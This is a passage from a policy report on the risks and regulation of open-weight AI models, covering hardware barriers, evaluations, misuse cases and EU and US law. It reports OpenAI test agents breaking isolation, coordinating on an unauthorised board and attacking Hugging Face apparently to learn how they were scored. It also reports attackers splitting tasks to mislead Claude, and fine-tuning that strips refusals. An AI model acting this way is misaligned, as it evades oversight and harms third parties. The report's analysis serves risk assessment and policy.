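| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 60 GB | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 billion | 10 GB | 1, or a good home graphics card |

These are minimums for the weights alone. K3's actual download is 1.56 terabytes, which would need 20 accelerators. The model also needs more memory to keep track of a conversation. Newer accelerators hold more, so eight or nine with 192 gigabytes each could replace the 18 to 20.

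A university, a bank or an army with its own data centre can therefore run K3 without telling anyone. A smaller group would probably have to rent machines. The cloud company would know who was paying and how many accelerators they had, but not necessarily which model they were running. Tse and colleagues conclude that misuse of the largest open-weight models is mostly a risk from well-resourced actors. This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary fraudsters, but much less so about hostile governments and rich criminal gangs.

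Weak hardware slows down the use of K3 more than it prevents it. Someone could keep K3 on an ordinary disk and read in the weights as the model needed them. At four bits each, the 104 billion parameters that K3 uses for each token come to 52 gigabytes. A fast home drive that reads 7 gigabytes a second would need more than seven seconds to load them, so an answer of 1,000 tokens would take about two hours. Keeping the most frequently used weights in memory would speed this up, but probably not enough to run a hacking campaign that takes thousands of steps. A person who wanted one answer about making a poison might be willing to wait. Hardware limits therefore protect better against crimes that require a lot of output than against the rare attack that governments most want to prevent.

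Compression reduces the hardware needed to run a model, but not enough to put K3 on a home graphics card. Most private users already run compressed models, and SentinelLABS found that 72% of the compressed formats it observed used four bits. Going down to two bits would shrink K3's weights to 700 gigabytes, with some loss of quality, but holding them would still take nine 80-gigabyte accelerators. Fitting K3 onto a home graphics card with 24 gigabytes would mean storing each weight in less than a tenth of a bit, which is impossible just by rounding the numbers more coarsely.

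Better small models are a bigger threat to the barrier. A 24-gigabyte card can hold up to 48 billion parameters at four bits, less whatever the model needs for working memory. If a model of this size can learn a skill, a hobbyist can use that skill at home, unseen. Developers can teach small models by distilling large ones, and no host can limit how much output they take from a large model they run themselves. So K3's size may keep it out of most homes, but small models may soon bring its abilities there. The delay will vary by skill, and authorities could track it by repeatedly testing both the best model anyone can download and the best one that fits on a home computer.

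### What outsiders can test

Access to a model's weights may not make much difference for simple tests. The British and American institutes published their evaluation of K3's hacking ability a week after the model launched, before Moonshot had released the weights, so they presumably used Moonshot's own service.

With the weights, the institutes could also train away K3's refusals to see what it knows, or retrain it as a determined attacker would. Tse and colleagues say this makes tests more realistic, since testers can use the same tools as their adversaries. The institutes could repeat a test a year later on an identical copy, comparing the file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, to confirm that nothing has changed. A host, by contrast, may change its model between tests without telling anyone.

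Public weights also allow much of the research known as interpretability, which tries to work out what a model is doing internally. When a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, h. Researchers can record h for many true statements and many false ones, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell them apart:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the statement is true, and w and b are numbers that the researchers fit to the examples. If the probe works on new statements, h contains information about truth. The model may not use that information, so the researchers can test this by changing h in the direction of w and seeing whether the answer changes. They can't do any of this through a service that only sends and receives text. Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek's release of R1 let independent researchers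 do safety research on a model close to the frontier.

Hidden behaviour is harder to check for. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), an opinion piece, argues that access to a model lets auditors and regulators find concealed faults, such as a tendency to repeat foreign propaganda or plant backdoors in code. They might well find some, but a developer could train a model to misbehave only after a particular sequence of five tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000⁵, or 10²⁵, possible sequences, far too many to try. Researchers with the weights can search more efficiently, for example by looking for unusual internal activity, but if they find nothing, the model may still have a backdoor.

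The need for hardware also limits who can do this work, since many university laboratories can't afford the 18 accelerators that a government institute can. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examines language-model research papers that used only one family of models. Qwen appeared in 22% of them, half of the roughly 44% that used an open-weight model. OpenAI's gpt-oss appeared in 0.7%. Qwen is probably popular largely because it includes many small models, so outside researchers may know small models better than frontier ones, even though both are equally public.

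### What weights leave out

Developers can release a model's weights without releasing its training data. James Landay of Stanford HAI says that without this data, researchers can't study how it shaped the model's cultural assumptions. Developers have also become more secretive about training data. Longpre and colleagues found that models whose training data was available fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

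This matters for enforcement when the alleged offence happened during training. If an authority wanted to know whether Moonshot had trained K3 on Claude's answers or on pirated books, the weights would contain clues at best. A model that recites a novel was probably trained on its text, but that text may have been quoted on a legal website. Cryptographers have designed ways for a developer to prove what it did and didn't train on without revealing the data. Casper and colleagues say these proofs would require far too much computing for a model trained on trillions of pieces of text.

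The weights also don't show what Moonshot found in its safety tests. They don't show exactly how Moonshot's own service behaves either, because the company may add filters and instructions that aren't in the download.

The developer of a hosted model could give inspectors all of this. It has the weights, training data, internal test results and user logs, so an inspector with full access to Anthropic could learn far more about Claude than anyone can learn about K3 by downloading it. But the inspector would need the company's consent or a legal right of access, and the public would have to trust the inspector's account. Public weights provide less information, but anyone can examine them without permission.

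Hosts' knowledge of their users is also limited. JP Schnapper-Casteras, writing for the Atlantic Council, says companies use fraudulent accounts and proxy services to evade a host's access controls. An account is a useful lead for investigators, but the name on it may be false.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best test so far of what a host can see came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

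METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation on 26 August. It reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to find out how the test was scored.

OpenAI had made and hosted these models, and they were running on its behalf. Nobody had downloaded them, and OpenAI could read their messages. It still didn't stop the attack or recognise it as its own until after the victim had gone public. Controlling the weights lets a company monitor a model, but a person or a reliable program still has to do the monitoring.

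The records did help afterwards, because METR could use them to count the agents, read what they had written and suggest a motive. OpenAI could also contain its agents once it knew about them. If a criminal gang had attacked Hugging Face with a downloaded model, investigators would have had the traces on Hugging Face's machines and probably little else. The gang would also have been unlikely to come forward, whereas OpenAI did so four days later.

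Schnapper-Casteras, relying on preliminary accounts, says the incident shows that new risks don't divide neatly into open and closed, or American and Chinese. The incident undermines the idea that a closed model is controlled, but it doesn't show that publishing the same model would have been as safe, because anyone could then have repeated the attack on purpose.

Hugging Face investigated the attack on its systems with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, after hosted models had blocked the work. A host could avoid such refusals by checking who its customers are and giving defenders a less restricted model, as OpenAI does with GPT-6 Cyber. But a company that has just been hacked may not have time to apply, and in this case one of the firms it might have applied to was the source of the attack. Because Hugging Face ran GLM 5.2 on its own machines, it needed nobody's approval and could keep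 the evidence to itself.

Public authorities largely depended on the companies involved. Hugging Face chose to report the break-in, and OpenAI identified its own agents from records that only it held. An authority that wanted to check OpenAI's account couldn't have downloaded the experimental model and tried to reproduce the behaviour. Even if the weights had been published, it would still have needed the test environment and the logs.

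## How much risk does an open release add?

Nobody can watch what people do with downloaded models, so anyone judging a release has to rely on tests run beforehand and harms discovered afterwards. Both have to be compared with what people could already do without the model. A model that explains how to make a bomb adds little danger if a web search turns up the same instructions, and much more if it doesn't.

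Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, which is the risk they add to what closed models, web search and other existing technology already pose. As a formula:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Expected harm is the sum of the damage from each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. Suppose that 200 criminals a year try to break into company networks, 10% of them succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If a new open-weight model raises the success rate to 12% and leads another 50 people to try, the expected harm rises to $30 million. The $10 million increase is the marginal risk. If defenders also use the model and hold the success rate to 9%, the marginal risk is only $2.5 million.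 If they cut it to 7%, the release reduces the expected harm. These numbers are invented, but they show why the risk a model adds doesn't depend on its abilities alone.

### Choosing the baseline

Kapoor and colleagues divide the analysis into six steps. An analyst identifies who might misuse the model and how, estimates how much of this harm already happens, and assesses how well existing defences cope. The analyst then presents evidence that open models make matters worse, estimates how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. Those studies weren't necessarily wrong, but on their own they didn't show that open models had increased the risk. Tse and colleagues say that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with the alternatives.

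Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework themselves to two kinds of misuse and reached different conclusions. They rated the marginal risk as low for finding software flaws automatically, because attackers had used automated tools for years and defenders could use the new models too. They rated it as considerable for sexual images of people who hadn't consented, because anyone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and other people could then use the fine-tuned model far more easily than Photoshop.

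The first judgement is now out of date. It was based on the assumption that better models wouldn't greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no criminal who had successfully used an open model in this way, but a hosted model has since found 81 serious flaws in Firefox. The record of harm shows that the judgement about images has held up better.

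Even a careful comparison of a new model with existing technology can mislead if every developer makes it separately. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases, though each looks acceptable on its own. If every release raises the expected harm by 5%, fifteen releases more than double it (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08). Each developer can still truthfully say that it added only 5%, because earlier releases now count as existing technology. An authority could avoid this by measuring from a fixed date or by setting a limit on total risk. It would still have to decide which developer must stop when the total reaches the limit, and that developer could fairly complain that its model was no worse than the others.

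The baseline also includes whatever defenders can do at the time. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a forum post from early 2026, recounts a dispute about this with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo expects closed models to be so far ahead by 2028 that governments using them would probably catch a terrorist group building a bioweapon with an open model. The post's author replies that closed models don't have a big enough lead, and that catching such groups would take worldwide surveillance, which no country could set up alone.

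Recent evidence on hacking supports the reply. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK AI Security Institute found open-weight models four to seven months behind the best hosted models in cyber skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Defenders with access to the best hosted models therefore have less time to find and repair flaws before attackers can download a similar model.

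### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers have often tested open-weight models by counting how many harmful requests the models refuse. This is a poor measure of danger because an attacker can remove the refusals. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it, using a method that Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

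Researchers testing gpt-oss-120b imagined an attacker with skilled engineers and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They altered the model by reinforcement learning, in which software rewards a model for the behaviour its trainers want. Rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests brought its refusals close to zero without making it less capable. For biology, they also trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist problems, including laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted mistakes. For hacking, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

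In the biology tests, the team compared the altered gpt-oss model with three open-weight rivals, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with a version of OpenAI's hosted model o3 that didn't refuse. In the hacking tests, they compared it only with the ordinary o3, which rarely refused.

| Test | What the model has to do | Result for the altered gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Biorisk Tacit Knowledge | Answer questions on practical know-how that is hard to look up | One point above o3, about level with Kimi K2 |
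| ProtocolQA | Find errors in laboratory protocols | Below o3 and human experts, slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Below o3, above the expert baseline, level with the open rivals |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explain why experiments with unpublished protocols failed | Below o3, clearly above the open rivals |
| Professional hacking challenges | Break into practice systems | Below o3, barely better than before the extra training |
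| Simulated networks | Carry out an attack from start to finish | 0% without hints, as for o3 |

SecureBio, a non-profit, supplied four more biology tests. On average across these, the altered model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

The hacking training achieved little because the original gpt-oss hadn't refused the challenges, and most of its failures had nothing to do with security knowledge. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live network would probably attract attention.

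According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered model fell short of OpenAI's "High" level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI also found that on most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability, and OpenAI went ahead with it.

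The study is much more informative than a refusal test, but it gives only a rough measure of marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to them. The comparison with o3 may instead understate the added risk. It used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what a clever attacker might extract from the hosted model, but nobody outside OpenAI could simply use that version. If real attackers got less out of o3, gpt-oss added more to their capabilities than the scores suggest. The team also had few specialist examples to train on, used fairly simple tools, and didn't restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. A determined attacker might do better on all three.

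A high score also doesn't show what a person could do with the model. The tests mostly used harmless questions as substitutes for dangerous ones, and nobody tried to make anything in a laboratory. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, criticises safety tests more generally for leaving the attacker vague, and wants developers to specify the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before they start testing. OpenAI's study did better than most because it specified a budget and a level of skill. But Zhang also quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Casper and colleagues still regard it as unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed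 ones.

The gpt-oss result wouldn't justify releasing a stronger model. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product from July 2025, as High in biology. Wallace and colleagues warn that successive releases could gradually bring open models to that level without any single release making a clear jump. They think even small open models may reach it.

### What the Kimi K3 test adds

There seems to be no published test of Kimi K3 that matches OpenAI's. The nearest thing is UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers only hacking and tests the model as Moonshot served it. Another evaluation, apparently of the older Kimi K2.5, found that an expert with ten hours and less than $500 of computing could cut refusals from 100% to 5% while keeping nearly all the model's abilities, according to Nexairi's *What is model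 distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*

The British and American institutes gave K3 two tasks. In the first, it had to turn 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for hacking in June. But K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome. The leading models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

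The second task was a simulated attack on a company network of about twenty machines, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable hosted models completed it in six and seven out of ten. The network had no defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. So K3 could sometimes take over a small, badly protected network once someone had given it a way in, but the result is weaker evidence about well-defended networks.

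How much risk K3 added depends on which models an attacker could already use. It was a clear improvement for anyone limited to open-weight models. It offered little to someone who could already use the best American models for attacks. However, the institutes tested those models with safeguards switched off, and the public versions have them on. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The release therefore most helped middling criminals who can run or rent a large model but can't reliably get past a hosted model's safeguards. Fine-tuning might have made K3 more dangerous than these figures suggest.

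### Sexual images

Recorded harm is a check on such tests, and the best evidence against open weights comes from image models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found nearly 35,000 downloadable variants of image models made to depict particular individuals, which people had downloaded almost 15 million times since late 2022. About 96% of the variants depicted women, and many of their descriptions indicated a sexual purpose. Someone could make a new variant from as few as 20 photographs in about 15 minutes on a good home graphics card. The downloads don't show how many images people made, but they do show that open weights are widely used to make them.

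The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that looks for child sexual abuse imagery online, counted 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of such abuse for 2025, up 14% on 2024 (*‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026). Over the same period, the number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443 (IWF, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*). Analysts placed 65% of the videos in the most extreme legal category (IWF, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse*, 2026). The number of reports containing such imagery rose from 193 to 491 (The Independent, *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%*, 2026).

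These figures don't easily fit a single trend. If the first two counts cover the same kind of material, the number of still images fell by about a third while videos multiplied. That could reflect a change in what the analysts were looking for, since the IWF says its video total depends partly on where they search and on what the public reports. But such a change doesn't easily explain so large an increase in videos, which came in a year when open-source video models became much more widely available.

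The totals don't show which model made each file, so they can't measure how much of the increase came from open weights. Other evidence suggests open models contributed a lot to it. The IWF says people can fine-tune models on photographs of real abuse, which a competent host wouldn't allow. Kapoor and colleagues add that many image models run on an ordinary laptop or even a phone, so they lack the hardware barrier that limits who can run Kimi K3. Laws against abusive imagery apply whichever model made it, but a host could have refused many of these requests before any image was made.

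Hosts don't always do this. In January 2026 users of X got Grok, the hosted chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce sexualised images of real women and of children. xAI had chosen to offer the feature with weak protections, but restricted it after a public outcry and investigations by several regulators.

### Hacking with open and hosted models

Criminals and spies have used open-weight models too, though public examples are fewer. In July 2025 CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's cyber response team, described a malicious program called LameHug. It sent written instructions to a version of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model, received computer commands in reply and ran them on the victim's machine. CERT-UA linked the program, with moderate confidence, to the Russian military hacking group APT28. The program reached Qwen through Hugging Face's online service, which could have cut off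 access if it had recognised what was happening. The hackers could also have rented the same model from another company.

This kind of evidence is easy to misread. The following month, the security company ESET announced that it had found the first AI-driven ransomware, PromptLock, but the program was a prototype by researchers at New York University and had no known victims. PromptLock used gpt-oss-20b through Ollama. A host couldn't have blocked it, because it was designed to work with a copy of the model under the attacker's control.

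The best-documented cases of serious misuse involve hosted models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude to spy on about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers told Claude that it worked for a security company doing defensive tests and divided the job into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

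Claude then did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work. It looked for weaknesses, wrote attack code, collected passwords and sorted stolen data, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each attack. The group broke into a small number of its targets. Claude also invented passwords and presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its output.

Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and spent the next ten days working out the extent of the campaign, closing accounts as it found them and warning victims. This suggests that a host can interrupt an attack and identify the victims, but it is poor evidence that hosting prevents misuse, because the safeguards had already failed by then. If the attackers had used a downloaded model, the victims might never have learned that AI was involved. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic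 hadn't published enough technical evidence for others to check its account.

Anthropic had reported a similar case three months earlier, in which a criminal used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. Both attackers could have avoided monitoring by downloading a free model. They may have chosen Claude because it was better than the free alternatives, or because they didn't expect to get caught. If they chose it for its quality, careful attackers will have less reason to use a hosted model as open models catch up.

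### Military and biological uses

The allegations about Chinese military use of Meta's models rest largely on published research. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at a People's Liberation Army academy, had adapted an early Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing intelligence. Meta said the army was not authorised to use its models, but Meta had no way to withdraw the one the researchers had adapted.

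A host that knew its customer could have refused to serve the project or closed the account. An army would also be unlikely to want to send its intelligence to an American company's servers, so the project probably needed open weights. It is less clear that the release made China's army much stronger. The model was small and old, nobody has shown that soldiers used ChatBIT in the field, and Chinese laboratories now publish much better models. Meta's release removed a contractual barrier, but the same weights add almost no military risk today.

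Biological misuse has the least evidence of actual harm, despite having the greatest potential for it. No publicly documented biological attack seems to have involved important help from an open-weight model. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 which found that language models didn't give people significantly better access to the information needed for an attack than the internet alone. They add that information may not be the main obstacle, since an attacker also has to obtain materials and do difficult laboratory work.

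Those studies used models far weaker than today's, and newer biology tests are designed to measure practical help in the laboratory. A company hosting a model could refuse dangerous questions, watch for users who split them into harmless-looking pieces, and alert the authorities. It might not catch everyone, but losing even an imperfect chance of stopping an attack matters when one success might kill many thousands of people. Open release could therefore add a serious biological risk long before there is a known case of such an attack.

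### Why the record favours open models

Most reports of AI-assisted hacking involve hosted models, partly because so many people use them and partly because the companies that host them write many of the reports. Anthropic could describe GTG-1002 because it had the attackers' conversations with Claude, but nobody has equivalent records for a group that runs Kimi K3 in its own data centre.

The number of public reports depends on how much misuse there is and on how likely someone is to detect and publish it:

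expected reports = cases of misuse × chance of detection × chance of publication

Suppose hosted models are misused in 100 cases, and hosts detect half of them and publish 60% of those, which makes 30 reports. Suppose also that downloaded models are misused in 300 cases, but investigators identify the model in only 4% of them and publish half of those, which makes six. Counting reports would make misuse of hosted models look five times as common as misuse of downloaded models, when it was actually a third as common. Nobody knows the real figures, so the true imbalance could be larger, smaller or in the other direction. Companies may also withhold embarrassing cases, which would make hosted models look safer than they are.

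The bias varies with the type of harm. The IWF can count abusive images wherever people made them, because the images circulate. LameHug contained the address of the service it used, which gave investigators the name of the model. When a model only gives advice, such as how to plan a break-in or fix a failed experiment, the advice may leave no trace outside the user's computer. An engineered epidemic would be impossible to miss, so the lack of one is evidence that nobody has caused one yet, but it doesn't show that open models give no help to people who are trying.

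Tse and colleagues suggest using the misuse that hosts detect as a guide to how people may be misusing comparable open models. This could reveal new methods early, and it is probably the best indirect evidence available. But it would miss methods that only work without a host, such as fine-tuning an image model on photographs of abuse, and authorities would learn least about people who download a model to keep others from seeing what they do with it. For these people, the best evidence may come from seized computers, where police can find both the model and the files it produced. Police usually get this evidence only after an arrest, often long after the harm.

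## Which laws already cover open-weight models, and have they been enforced?

Lawmakers have placed most duties on developers, and many of these apply before or at release, whereas police usually find a model on a suspect's computer only after the damage is done. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules. California has a narrower law in force, New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and China regulates the AI services that companies offer to its public. No authority seems to have fined anyone under these laws for publishing a model's weights.

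### What the EU requires of an open release

Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose AI model is whoever develops it and puts it on the EU market, wherever they are based. As a rough test, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and can produce language, or turn text into images or video. A developer acting commercially puts such a model on the market when it uploads the model to a hub, even if it charges nothing, and the developer is then the provider rather than the hub.

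The official text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page requires every provider to keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers outside the EU must also appoint an EU representative. Developers of free and open-source models do not have to fulfill the first two duties or appoint a representative, on the theory that published weights already make a model transparent. They must still adopt a copyright policy and publish the summary, because weights reveal little about training data.

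Many open-weight models don't qualify for this exemption. The European Commission says a licence doesn't qualify if it restricts use above a certain scale or makes some businesses obtain a separate commercial licence. Kimi K3 is probably not free and open-source in the Act's sense, even though anyone can download it, because Moonshot requires a separate agreement from larger firms that sell access to models. Moonshot's other condition, displaying the model's name, might be allowed as ordinary attribution.

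The exemption also does not apply if a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computing as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. It could use this power on a small model that gained dangerous skills through distillation.

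A common estimate of training compute is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so training it on about 16 trillion tokens takes 10²⁵ operations. Moonshot trained the much smaller K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, so K3 has probably passed the 10²⁵ threshold.

Providers of such models must test them, including by attacking them, and must reduce the risks they find. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), these risks include biological and chemical weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control. Providers must also report serious incidents and protect their models against cyberattack.

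A voluntary code of practice helps companies show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that Amazon, Mistral and OpenAI, which all publish weights, have signed the code and that Meta hasn't. Meta still has to obey the Act, and the Commission warns companies that haven't signed to expect more questions.

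Developers that put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This extension covers DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1, but not gpt-oss, which OpenAI released on 5 August 2025. The Commission doesn't require developers to retrain the older models if that is impossible or disproportionately burdensome.

### When someone else alters the model

A person who downloads a model and changes it can become the provider of the new version. The Act doesn't specify when this happens, so the European Commission supplied a test. The modifier becomes a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, the Commission looks at whether the change used more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, that gives:

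threshold = 10²⁵ / 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The same figure applies if the original model poses systemic risk and the modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing went into it. To reach that figure, someone would have to fine-tune Kimi K3 on more than 5 trillion tokens. If a data-centre chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the job would take 2.3 million chip-hours and cost about $4.6 million.

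Removing a model's safeguards takes far less:

| Alteration | Operations | Fraction of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes on a laptop doing 10¹³ operations a second | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 1 in 560 million |
| Fine-tuning Kimi K3 on 10 million tokens | 6.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1 in 530,000 |
| $200 of chip time at the price above | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 1 in 23,000 |
| Fine-tuning Kimi K3 on 300 million tokens | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 1 in 18,000 |

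The first row roughly matches the laptop test by the Financial Times and Alice, the third row roughly matches the attack on Llama 2-Chat 70B, and the last row roughly matches the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance*. All three used smaller models than K3, and none of the people who ran them would have come near the threshold.

The rule depends on how much new training a model received, and training a model to stop refusing takes very little. The European Commission could still argue that stripping the safeguards from a dangerous model significantly changes its systemic risk, since the threshold of one third of the original model's training compute is only an indication and the guidelines don't bind the courts. But the Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", when they exceed that threshold. Someone who uploads an altered model as a hobby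 may also fall outside the definition of a provider because they aren't acting commercially.

A much lower threshold would turn hospitals and law firms that fine-tune a model for their own work into regulated AI developers. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, would then have to deal with thousands of such developers.

The Commission's reasoning may offer another way to hold developers responsible. The Commission says that a developer can't reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold will change the risk, which implies that it should foresee how smaller ones will. Developers know that users can easily remove refusals. So a developer that publishes a model with systemic risk should arguably test it with the refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and be held responsible for the result. This would put responsibility on a company the authorities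 can find, but only for what it did before the release.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model and require the provider to reduce risks. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the limit is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million.

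The AI Office sent its first requests for information later that month. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office.

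Some of the recipients were Chinese, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), but the Commission didn't name them, so it isn't public whether Moonshot was among them. The second set of requests is directly relevant to open-weight models because the duty to summarise training data applies to every provider, and downloading a model can't reveal what data it was trained on. Receiving a request doesn't mean that a company has broken the law.

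The Commission put its most pointed questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, about models they host. On 6 November it asked them for more information about agents that had escaped from tests. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

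In December, Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission might open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. The Commission said it had so far sent only requests for information.

Any case might fail because the Act may not cover these incidents. It largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and specialists doubt that it applies here, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. A Commission official thinks the Act can apply when a model breaks out of a test and affects the EU market. Open weights didn't cause this uncertainty, and a lack of results after four months is weak evidence about whether the law can work on open-weight models.

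The AI Office also has limited staff. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Open weights make part of the unit's work easier. It could download Kimi K3 without asking the developer for access, though it would need the hardware to run it. By contrast, the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model by May without getting access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Since August, the Commission has been able to fine a provider that refuses access for an evaluation.

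The European Commission's strongest power would be less effective against an open-weight model. According to its *Article 93* page, the Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If it made such a request about K3, Moonshot could delete the files from its Hugging Face page, close its own service and ask customers to destroy their copies, but it couldn't make them do so.

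The Commission would also struggle to fine Moonshot for those surviving copies. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a fine requires an intentional or negligent failure, and a company that had done everything in its power could argue that its failure was neither. The Commission would have a better case if Moonshot had published the model without assessing its risks properly.

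### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. By the same rough formula, Kimi K3 would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach that level, roughly ten times as many as K2 had. One of the strongest open-weight models therefore probably falls outside California's law, largely because its design reduces the computing needed for training.

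The developer of a model above the threshold must publish a report on it when making it available to others, whether through a server or as a download. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

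SB 53 adds the computing used to modify a model to the computing used in its original training, and it has no one-third rule. It's therefore unclear whether someone who makes a small change to a very large model would become a "frontier developer". Even if they did, a hobbyist wouldn't meet the revenue test for the heavier duties.

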